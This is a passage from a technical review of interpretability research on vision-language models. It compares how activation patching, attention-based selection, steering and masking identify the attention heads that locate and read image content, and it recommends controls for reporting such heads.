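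Here $s^{*}$ is a score in the corrupted run and $s'$ is the same score after copying. If "puppy" trails "goat" by 3 points before copying and by 1 point after, the effect is 2.

One way to corrupt an image is to add random noise to its tokens. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still does this, with enough noise to reduce accuracy to chance. Noise destroys all the information in the image at once, so if copying back a head's activity restores the answer, that head could have carried almost any of that information. The noisy vectors are also unlike those of any real image, the same problem that grey squares cause in deletion tests.

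Researchers can instead use a second ordinary input that differs from the first in one known way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses one run in which the model gives a strawberry's usual colour, red, and another in which it gives the colour in the picture, blue. Copying activity between the runs in both directions shows which colour a component carried. The pairs also need balancing, so *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) makes each of two answers correct equally often. Otherwise, a head that favoured "left" for every picture could look as if it carried information about position.

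### "Universal" heads in BLIP and LLaVA

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from existing photo collections. In one pair, one photo shows a puppy lying on grass and the other shows a goat lying on grass, and the question offers both animals as answers. Other pairs differ in the state of an object or the emotion on a face. To corrupt the text instead, the researchers kept the image and replaced both answer options with wrong ones.

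In BLIP, the results from image pairs pointed to feed-forward networks in the middle layers, while those from noise pointed only to the last layer. The researchers trust the image-pair results more, partly because these agree with the results from corrupting the text and with earlier work on language models. That agreement offers some support but isn't independent proof, since a model could process images and text in different layers.

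They then patched one head at a time and looked for heads whose effect was two standard deviations above the average on all three datasets. They called these heads universal and found three among BLIP's cross-attention heads:

| Head | Input change that revealed it | Role assigned |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Image or text | Object detection |
| (5, 3) | Image | Object suppression |
| (0, 11) | Text | Outlier suppression |

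Head (3, 0) attends from a noun to the matching patches, and from an emotion word to the mouth. Head (5, 3) attends to outliers, which are patches with extremely high average attention, and away from the named object, but on faces it avoids the outliers. Head (0, 11) also avoids outliers and spreads its attention evenly over the rest of the image.

Patching selected these heads, but their roles were inferred from their attention maps. The evidence that head (3, 0) affects the answer is causal, but the evidence that it does so by detecting objects is only observational. The distinction matters because head (0, 11) attends to most of the picture, yet copying its output had no significant effect when the images differed. It therefore seems to have passed on little that distinguished a puppy from a goat.

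The main text lists seven universal heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, meaning heads that responded to both kinds of corruption. The attention maps of all seven showed outlier suppression. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not link words to image regions. That conclusion is too strong, because Kang and colleagues found heads in the same model that locate a described object well enough to draw a box around it. Golovanevsky and colleagues examined the heads with the largest effects at the "Assistant:" marker, where the model begins its reply. Heads that match words to objects may act at other tokens or have smaller effects.

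The BLIP results also cover a minority of the questions about subjects, verbs and objects. The patching experiments used only questions BLIP got right, and it gave exactly the right answer to just 16.1% of the questions in that dataset.

### The letter inside the star

Copying activity between a puppy run and a goat run can fail to reveal some kinds of information. If a head passes on only where to look, copying its output from the puppy run into the goat run has no effect, because the goat is in the same place as the puppy. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota and colleagues designed pairs in which each kind of information would produce a different answer.

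They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model predicted its answer at the final colon. They then copied activity from a source run into a target run. The following example has the same structure as their source-target pairs.

| Run | Question | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
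|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Letter in the heart? | Triangle, A | Heart, D | Circle, M | Star, E |
| Target | Letter in the star? | Star, T | Circle, K | Heart, P | Triangle, R |

Without intervention, the target run gives T. The letter it gives after copying shows what the copied activity contained:

| Answer in the target run | What the copied activity contained |
|---|---|
| T | Nothing that changed the answer |
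| D | The source's finished answer |
| K | The location of the source's answer, panel 2 |
| P | The source's request, "heart" |
| R | The source's arrangement of shapes, with the star in panel 4 |

The researchers first copied the whole residual stream at the colon, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the answer stayed T in at least 99.6% of cases. From layer 23 to layer 29, the usual answer was K, peaking at 78.6% at layer 24. From layer 30 onwards, it was D in at least 95% of cases. The colon token therefore holds the location of a panel, which the paper calls a pointer, several layers before it holds a letter.

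To find where the pointer comes from, they copied the outputs of individual heads at the word for the shape. Copying sixteen heads together from layers 15 to 21, which they call binding heads, changed the answer to K in 85.9% of cases. Copying the same number of random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%. They ranked the heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to copy, and measured the effect on 500 more, so these percentages are less likely to be inflated by selection than the best result from the comic-strip steering.

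Another 16 heads, called relay heads, then carry the pointer from the word "star" to the colon. When these heads read values from a run in which only the binding heads' outputs had changed, the answer became K in 89.0% of cases. Blocking their attention to the text left only 7.8% of answers correct, compared with 99.8% when random heads were blocked instead. The relay heads read text tokens in this step, so a heatmap over the image would not show the transfer.

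Finally, 32 gaze heads at the colon use the pointer to read the letter. Copying their queries changed the answer to K in 74.0% of cases, while copying the queries of random heads never did. When the researchers copied the binding heads' outputs but kept the gaze heads' queries from the target run, the answer stayed T in 98.4% of cases. The copied pointer therefore affects the answer through these queries.

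### Copying queries, keys and values separately

Copying a head's queries, keys and values separately shows what each contributes. The table uses the letters from the example above. The first two rows each use the eight heads with the strongest effect for the part copied, and most of these are binding heads.

| Where the heads act | Copied from the source | Answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
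| "star" | Queries | P | 81.0% |
| "star" | Image keys | R | 83.1% |
| "star" | Queries and image keys | K | 95.0% |
| "star" | Image values (binding heads) | T | 95.4% |
| Colon | Queries (gaze heads) | K | 74.0% |
| Colon | Image keys (gaze heads) | T | 93.2% |
| Colon | Image values (gaze heads) | A | 93.7% |

At the word "star", the queries encode the request and the image keys encode the arrangement of the shapes. A heatmap depends on both, so if the bright area moves to another panel, the map alone can't show whether the queries or the keys changed.

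The binding heads attend to matching panels, so a map from the word "star" should be bright on panel 1, which contains a T. The rows for image values show that the model still answered T when these heads took their image values from the source run, where panel 1 contains an A. The heads had therefore passed on the panel's location rather than its letter. The same swap in the gaze heads changed the answer to A. Two heads can therefore have similar attention maps even though one locates the panel and the other reads its letter.

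The separation isn't perfect. Copying the queries at "star" produced K instead of P in 8.1% of cases, because some of those queries already contained part of the pointer.

Sixteen other heads, called language heads, influence the language of the answer but do not supply its visual content. The researchers removed the letters and asked the model about coloured shapes in English, German, French and Chinese. When they copied the gaze heads' outputs from a run with a different picture and language, the model named the other run's shape in the language of its own question in 82.0% of cases. When they copied the language heads' outputs instead, it named the shape in its own picture in the other run's language in 95.3% of cases. If a German question about a circle produces "Kreis", the gaze heads supply the idea of a circle and the language heads help make the word German.

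The method can also distinguish between ways of keeping track of a list. Suppose the source run has listed letters from panels 2 and 4, and the target's hearts are in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the copied activity held a count of two, the target run would skip two hearts and answer from panel 3. If it held the set of finished panels, the target run would start with panel 1. If it held the last position reached, the target run would continue with panel 6. Copying the comma's residual stream from layers 13 to 18 mostly gave the letter in panel 3, while copying it at layer 20 gave the letter in panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The comma token seems to hold a count in the earlier layers and a position in the image by layer 20.

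### Heads found by patching or by attention

Gandikota and Bau had found their gaze heads by tracking how attention moved across comic strips. Gandikota and colleagues compared the top 100 gaze heads with the 32 heads they found by patching. They also ranked heads by attention on the new letter task. The table shows how often the answer changed as expected.

| Heads | Queries copied | Image values copied |
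|---|---|---|
| 32 found by patching | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| Top 100 by attention, comic strips | 64.2% | 50.0% |
| Top 32 by attention, letter task | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Top 100 by attention, letter task | 65.3% | 93.4% |

The first two rows differ in task as well as method, so patching may not account for all of its large advantage there. When both methods use the letter task, 100 heads chosen by attention do as well on image values as 32 chosen by patching. Patching still gives a more precise list, since the top 32 heads by attention do much worse. The query column somewhat favours the heads chosen by patching, because the researchers selected them with the same intervention, although on different pairs.

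These percentages understate how well attention found the gaze heads, since 29 of the 32 were in the top 100 by attention on the letter task. But the top 100 by attention on the comic strips included only 3 of the 18 heads that bind the shape to a panel (the binding heads and two more from the query and key searches), 4 of the 16 relay heads, and none of the language heads. We would expect one or two from each group by chance.

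The attention score missed the binding heads partly because it measures attention to the image from the end of the prompt, whereas these heads act at the word "star". In questions with several correct panels, the 18 heads put 79.6% of their image attention on the matching panels, so a score measured from that word might well have found them. It still wouldn't have shown that they were passing on locations instead of letters.

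### Two routes for the same letter

Most answers stayed the same when the researchers cut the 32 gaze heads off from the image, but copying new queries into those heads usually changed the answer.

With the gaze heads blocked, the colon token could still get the letter from the tokens between "star" and the colon, which had already read it from the image. To check whether other heads at the colon also take over, the researchers blocked the gaze heads and searched all 1,152 heads again. Copying the queries of the best replacements changed the answer to K in at most 5.6% of cases.

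| What could not attend to the image | Answers still correct |
|---|---|
| Gaze heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| Every head at the colon | 98.5% |
| Tokens between "star" and the colon | 96.4% |
| Gaze heads at the colon and the tokens between | 2.6% |

The answer fails only when both routes are blocked. The second row also shows that a map from the colon could be badly misleading. With every head there cut off from the image, the map would be entirely dark, yet the model would still read the letter correctly almost every time. Oddly, blocking every head at the colon caused a smaller drop than blocking only the 32, so the size of a drop doesn't always reflect how much information an intervention removed.

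How much the model needs these heads depends on its size. Blocking the gaze heads left only 25.5% of answers correct in the 2B version of Qwen3-VL, but left all of them correct in the 32B version. The 32B version also kept every answer when its relay heads could not attend to the text, although copying the values those heads read still changed the answer in 84.0% of cases. The smaller model seems to have fewer alternative routes, so a test that only switches heads off could make the same mechanism look important in one version of a model and unimportant in another.

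### Counting dots

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied counting, where the answer isn't written in the picture. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs of white images with different numbers of black dots, such as three and five, in otherwise matching layouts. They copied the residual streams of different groups of tokens from one run into the other and recorded how often the answer changed to the other image's number.

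Before layer 15, copying the image tokens had the largest effect. From layer 15 onwards, their effect fell sharply, while that of the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. Information about the number of dots therefore moves from the image tokens to the token that produces the answer, mainly in layers 15 to 22. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) copied activity at a single layer in nine models, using pictures of blue and yellow bananas, and found information that was still in the image tokens. Copying only the image tokens reproduced most of the effect of copying both image and text tokens, while copying only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers.

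Che and colleagues then patched single heads and found that 43 of the 784 had an effect above their threshold. To see what each head added to the residual stream, they converted its output into word scores, using a version of the logit lens with a learned adjustment for each layer. The table shows five of the 20 most important heads.

| Head | Effect on the answer's score | Attention on the image | Top decoded word is the right number |
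|---|---|---|---|
| (26, 26) | 0.80 | 3.4% | 55% |
| (26, 25) | 0.72 | 31.4% | 77% |
| (18, 10) | 0.52 | 93.7% | 3% |
| (16, 1) | 0.39 | 90.3% | 0% |
| (19, 17) | 0.10 | 94.2% | 5% |

The researchers call the two heads in layer 26 aggregation heads, whose outputs often match the final count. The other three are routing heads, which attend mostly to the image. The head with the largest effect puts only 3.4% of its attention on the image, so selecting heads by how much they attend to the image would miss it. Heads (18, 10) and (19, 17) put almost the same share of their attention on the image, but (18, 10) has about five times the effect.

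It is less clear where the model converts the dots into a number. The main text says routing heads translate visual information into numerical concepts, but an appendix says they do not directly encode numbers. The figures for the three routing heads above fit the appendix better. The categories also overlap. Head (22, 13) gives 53.8% of its attention to the image, and its top decoded word is the right number 48% of the time.

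Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same transfer to the last prompt token, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not. LLaVA counted the dots correctly in only 24% of the images, so it may never have learned a reliable way to count. Che and colleagues also consider it intractable to map all the heads involved, partly because some heads duplicate what others do.

### From panels and dots to photographs

Simple images let researchers change one thing at a time, but the heads found with them may be specialised for simple tasks. When the panels contained three-letter words and the model had to write the word, copying the gaze heads' image values made it write the source's word in only 1.4% of cases. With small drawings of objects, copying the gaze heads' outputs changed the answer to the source's object in 9.8% of cases. A new search found 32 heads for which this figure was 86.1%, and only 14 of them were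 original gaze heads. The original set thus works well for reading a letter but doesn't carry all the information the model takes from a location.

The result also depends on the wording of the question. When two more sentences followed the word "star", copying the binding heads' outputs at that word changed the answer to K in only 52.0% of cases. Copying them at the following tokens as well raised this to 87.0%. The same heads were still responsible, but they acted at more tokens, so an experiment limited to one word would have underestimated their effect.

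Gandikota and colleagues also tested other model families but did not search them for heads. Copying the residual stream at the colon moved the pointer in 65.5% to 84.0% of cases in four of six models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. In Gemma-3-12B and Idefics3-8B, it moved the pointer in 30.5% and 38.5% of cases, not far above the 25% expected from choosing a panel at random. These two models may spread the pointer over several tokens.

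The panels made the images easier to study. On a blank canvas with scattered shapes, the same heads still moved the pointer, but hiding a shape no longer stopped the model from naming its letter. The model named the letter every time when the researchers stopped all text tokens from attending to the area around the shape, and in 84.2% of cases when they hid every image token closer to that shape than to any other. The vision encoder had spread information about the letter far beyond the shape.

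The same problem limits the evidence from photographs. When the model listed objects in COCO images, the gaze heads attended more to the object it named next than to the one it had just named in 83.6% of lists. This agrees with the panel results, but it comes from observing attention, not from patching. Hiding the next object's region from all text tokens left 70% of the lists unchanged.

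## What happens when the same heads face both tests

Gandikota and Bau tested their gaze heads by steering them, while *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* tested its visual retrieval heads by deleting their output. The two studies also used different questions, images and random controls, so comparing them can't show whether the heads that can redirect an answer are the ones the model depends on. Kadir and Sonntag used twelve methods to select sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and tested every set with both steering and masking.

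### Twelve ways to choose a hundred heads

Each of the twelve methods ranks heads by their average attention to the image region that a question is about. The images were strips of six panels, 400 strips of each kind, and the methods differ in three choices:

- The question identifies a panel by position ("What is happening in the second panel from the left?") or by description ("Find the truck.").
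- The query tokens are the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the tokens of the answer.
- The panels are comics or COCO photographs.

Kadir and Sonntag took these options from the two earlier studies, so the recipe for gaze heads (position question, last token, comics) is one of the twelve. For each recipe, they kept the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, then counted how many stayed in the top 100 when they changed one choice.

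| What changed | Heads shared, out of 100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Question type | 55 | 35–79 |
| Query token | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random sets would share about 9 heads. The middle column gives medians, but the median for question type falls between two separate groups of results. Changing the question type left only 35 to 37 heads in common when the last token was the query token, and 73 to 79 when the question's words were the query tokens.

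The last token also gave the most distinct sets of heads of any query token. Sets found from the question's words and from the answer's tokens shared 70 to 79 heads, but last-token sets shared only 36 to 51 with either. The choice of images mattered least, but both kinds had the same six-panel layout, so the figure of 84 is weak evidence of how a different layout would affect the result.

### How the two scores work

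For the steering test, the model saw four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and a question with four lettered options, each matching one photograph. It didn't write an answer. Kadir and Sonntag read the probabilities of the four letters from a single run and rescaled them to sum to 1. They steered the chosen heads to the cell with the correct answer $c$, then to the cell of a wrong answer $d$, and compared the probability of the correct letter:

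$$\text{steering score} = P(c \mid \text{steered to } c) - P(c \mid \text{steered to } d)$$

If the correct letter gets 0.60 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, the score is 0.35. If it gets 0.60 in both, the score is 0, because the direction of steering made no difference. A negative score means the correct answer was less likely after steering to the correct cell than after steering to the wrong one.

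In the masking test, Kadir and Sonntag gave the model a photograph and had it choose which of four options the photograph showed. They then stopped the chosen heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They repeated this with a photograph that showed none of the four options and subtracted the second drop from the first.

For example, for one of the sets found from the question's words, masking lowered the probability of the answer from 0.995 to 0.883 with the matching photograph, a drop of 0.112. With the other photograph, the probability of the same answer rose from 0.217 to 0.230, which counts as a drop of −0.013. The masking score is 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

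### What the model needs

Kadir and Sonntag compared every set with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The table gives the scores for all twelve sets, with the mean steering score of the random sets in brackets. The mean masking scores of the random sets were all within 0.004 of zero.

| Question and query token | Masking, comics | Masking, photos | Steering, comics | Steering, photos |
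|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) |
| Position, question's words | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) |
| Position, answer | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) |
| Description, last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) |
| Description, question's words | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) |
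| Description, answer | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) |

On the masking test, the four sets of heads found from the question's words each beat all 20 of their random sets, and none of the four last-token sets did. The two sets that combined the question's words with a description had by far the highest scores. Kadir and Sonntag tested these two against 250 random sets each, and both sets beat every one.

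With 20 random sets as controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for tests of twelve sets. With 250 controls, the lowest possible value is 1/251, which stays just under 0.05 when the correction multiplies it by twelve. The paper reports that only the two sets with extra controls remained significant after the correction, but the other ten had too few controls to do so.

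A drop after masking could still come from general damage to the model. Results on the second photograph can't rule this out, because the model was already close to guessing on it and its performance had little room to fall. Kadir and Sonntag therefore masked sets chosen to be disruptive, including all the heads in three whole layers and 400 random heads. None scored above 0.025. The most useful control was the 100 heads with the most attention on images in general, which scored −0.002 even though they included 38 to 48 heads from each of the sets found from the question's words. High attention to images therefore doesn't explain why the other sets are necessary.

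The effect was modest on this easy question, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.88 after masking. The effect was larger on a harder test, in which Kadir and Sonntag used a grid of four photographs and hid either the relevant cell or another cell from the heads. Greying out the relevant cell altogether would give a score of 0.716 on this test. The sets of heads found from the question's words or the answer's tokens scored between 0.181 and 0.381, and the last-token sets scored at most 0.007.

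The grid result also narrows an apparent disagreement with *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, which preferred to find heads using answer tokens. Its models wrote out box coordinates, so heads could keep attending to the image throughout the answer. Kadir and Sonntag's model only had to pick a letter at the end of the prompt, which left a smaller role for heads that act during generation. Even so, performance on the grid clearly depended on heads found from answer tokens.

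### Why last-token heads might not be needed

Kadir and Sonntag also masked one of the two strongest sets of heads at only some tokens. Stopping these heads from attending to the image at the question and answer options gave a score of 0.140, slightly higher than masking them at every token. Stopping them only at the last token gave 0.000. The model evidently uses the image while processing the question and then passes the result through text tokens.

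*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) supports this account with an experiment on yes/no questions in the same model. When the question followed the image, cutting the final token's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. When the question came first, the same cut didn't lower accuracy, but cutting the final token's attention to the image lowered it by 9.6 points. So last-token heads might matter more in prompts that put the image last, which Kadir and Sonntag didn't test.

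Last-token heads with a masking score of zero may still carry image content that also reaches the answer by another route, as gaze heads did in the experiment with letters inside shapes.

Attention from the right words doesn't guarantee that a head is needed either. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four models several images at once and asked about one of the images. They ranked the heads once by how often attention from the word for the object picked out the right image, and again by how well a small trained network could identify that image from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings.

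Deleting the shared heads lowered accuracy most consistently, and by more than deleting random heads. Deleting heads that only attended to the right image had a weaker and less consistent effect, and deleting heads chosen only for their output lowered accuracy little more than deleting random ones. We would expect this if a useful head has to both find the right image and pass on information about it.

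### Steering at full strength

No set steered significantly better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so the choice of control could decide the result. A set that scores 0.17 would be 0.51 above the lowest control and 0.67 below the highest. Drawing random heads from any layer gave a similar range, and how much the random heads attended to images explained almost none of the variation.

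There was one exception to this result: when Kadir and Sonntag also matched the controls for attention to images, four sets found with position questions beat all 20 controls. They give this little weight because these controls varied widely too. But ranking a set among its controls already accounts for that variation, and we would expect fewer than one of the twelve sets to beat all 20 by chance. The four sets share many heads, so they aren't independent successes, but they do suggest that the selected heads have some advantage.

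A bigger problem is the steering strength. The main experiment followed Gandikota and Bau in adding 10,000 to the target cell's attention scores, which also removes a head's attention to text. Kadir and Sonntag tried weaker steering on four of the twelve sets, in a pilot with 200 questions and five random sets each. The table compares the pilot's results at a strength of 3 with the main results. Means for the random sets are again in brackets.

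| Head set | Strength 3 | Strength 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Description, question's words, comics | 0.869 (−0.103) | 0.173 (−0.086) |
| Description, question's words, photos | 0.789 (0.204) | 0.148 (0.147) |
| Position, last token, comics | 0.308 (−0.134) | −0.003 (−0.039) |
| Position, last token, photos | 0.027 (0.072) | 0.159 (0.092) |

At the weaker setting, the first three sets beat all five of their controls, the first two by a wide margin. Five controls are too few for a firm conclusion, as Kadir and Sonntag say. But these gaps are large enough that the main result is best read as a finding about extreme steering, which may well be wrong for gentler steering.

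Evidence from audio models suggests why steering strength matters. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) steered heads to make a model describe one of six speakers in a recording. In the audio model Ultravox, at a strength of 2, 82% of the attention gained by the target speaker came from the other speakers. At a strength of 5, only 17% did, and the rest came from the words of the prompt and an attention sink. At 10,000, the other speakers' share was 7%. In Kadir and Sonntag's test, strong steering may have stopped the heads from attending to the question and its options.

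### Forced choices and other models

The test format may matter as much as the steering strength. Steering the gaze heads redirected most of the free descriptions in Gandikota and Bau's test, but steering heads found the same way gave a score of about zero on Kadir and Sonntag's grid. Ovis1.5 shows a similar contrast, with forced-choice scores within 0.05 of zero. A test that barely detects an effect this large is weak evidence that the effect isn't specific to certain heads.

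A forced choice needs no judge and gives an exact number on every run, but it also turns any disruption of the model into a preference among four letters. If steering leaves a model unable to write a sensible sentence, Gandikota and Bau's judge records a miss, while the forced choice still returns four probabilities that sum to 1. Some of the spread among random sets may come from this disruption.

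Only Qwen3-VL-8B was tested with the full design. The masking result for descriptions and the question's words also appeared in two other models, with lower scores of 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a last-token set was also slightly necessary, with a score of 0.024.

Kadir and Sonntag tested five more models on eight benchmarks. All 25 sets found from the question's words or the answer's tokens had higher masking scores than the single random set each was compared with. The last-token set was weak in four of the models, scoring no more than 0.024, but in Qwen3.5-9B it scored 0.223, about as much as the question and answer sets.

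### Earlier claims that relied on one random control

Gandikota and Bau's main comparison was with a single random set of heads. Steering the gaze heads did redirect most answers, but it is now less certain whether another hundred heads from the same layers could have done the same, since one control can't show how much random sets vary.

Gandikota and Bau's random sets, which came in five different sizes, all scored within about six points of each other, which is somewhat reassuring. If free-description scores varied as much as forced-choice scores did, we would expect a wider spread, unless the sets had many heads in common. But the control drawn from heads below the median gaze score did far better than the random sets.

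Das found that the spread across random sets of heads depends on the model. In Ultravox, five random sets of 29 heads, matched by layer, steered between 0.8% and 65.0% of answers to the target. The set under test steered 38.3%, so comparing it with only one random set could have made it look either useful or useless. In Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads each steered between 13.3% and 15.8% of answers.

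Larger effects can stand out even when results from control heads vary widely. Das's sets of 66 to 74 heads beat all five of their controls in each of three audio models. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* reports a similar result for VLMs on questions about left and right. Steering random heads had unstable effects, but steering heads selected by a causal test produced gains larger than that variation. Steering can therefore single out particular heads, if the experiment includes enough controls to show it.

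The claim about visual retrieval heads has stronger support. It also relied on one random set of heads per model, but the standard deviation across 250 random sets in Kadir and Sonntag's masking test was only 0.007. Deleting the retrieval heads also reduced box accuracy several times more than deleting random heads did. These drops may still reflect general damage to the model, because the retrieval-head study deleted the heads' whole output and didn't match its random heads by layer.

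Deleting random heads occasionally has a large effect too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), deleting one matched random set of heads in the text model Pythia 1B raised a score from 4.05% to 36.05%. The average score for eight other random sets was 8.02%. In another text model, OLMo 1B, the scores for all the random sets were within about one point of each other.

### Rules for reporting a set of heads

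Kadir and Sonntag draw several recommendations from their results:

- State the query token, question type and images used to find the heads. Changing the query token alone replaced about half of the top 100.
- Compare the heads with many random sets, matched by layer and by attention to images, and report where they rank. A single random set can land almost anywhere in a steering test.
- For a masking claim, also test sets of heads chosen to cause general damage. A drop in accuracy doesn't otherwise distinguish heads that carry the relevant evidence from heads that are important for everything.
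- Check that a benchmark converted into a new format still requires the image. In one converted set of mathematics questions, the model got 85.0% right with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one. On another benchmark, the answer to about 80% of the questions was "1".
- Vary the number of heads. Masking the top 20 in the two strongest sets gave scores of only 0.036 and 0.015, so a test limited to 20 heads could easily have missed the effect.

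Testing against many random controls need not take much compute. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chose five heads in the text model GPT-2 using half of the data and tested them on the other half against 1,000 random sets matched by layer. Huang measured each head's effect once and averaged the results for different groups of five. This shortcut misses cases where two heads can compensate for each other, so it supports claims about single heads better than claims about a whole set.

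Huang's results also support the rule about general damage. The five heads affected a copying task more than any random set did. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274).

Huang adds a more basic check that the code removes the intended head. One existing program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. None of the five heads it ranked highest were among the five found by the corrected version.

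Kadir and Sonntag's list doesn't include varying the steering strength. Their pilot suggests it should, because three of the four sets tested looked much more specific at a strength of 3 than at 10,000.
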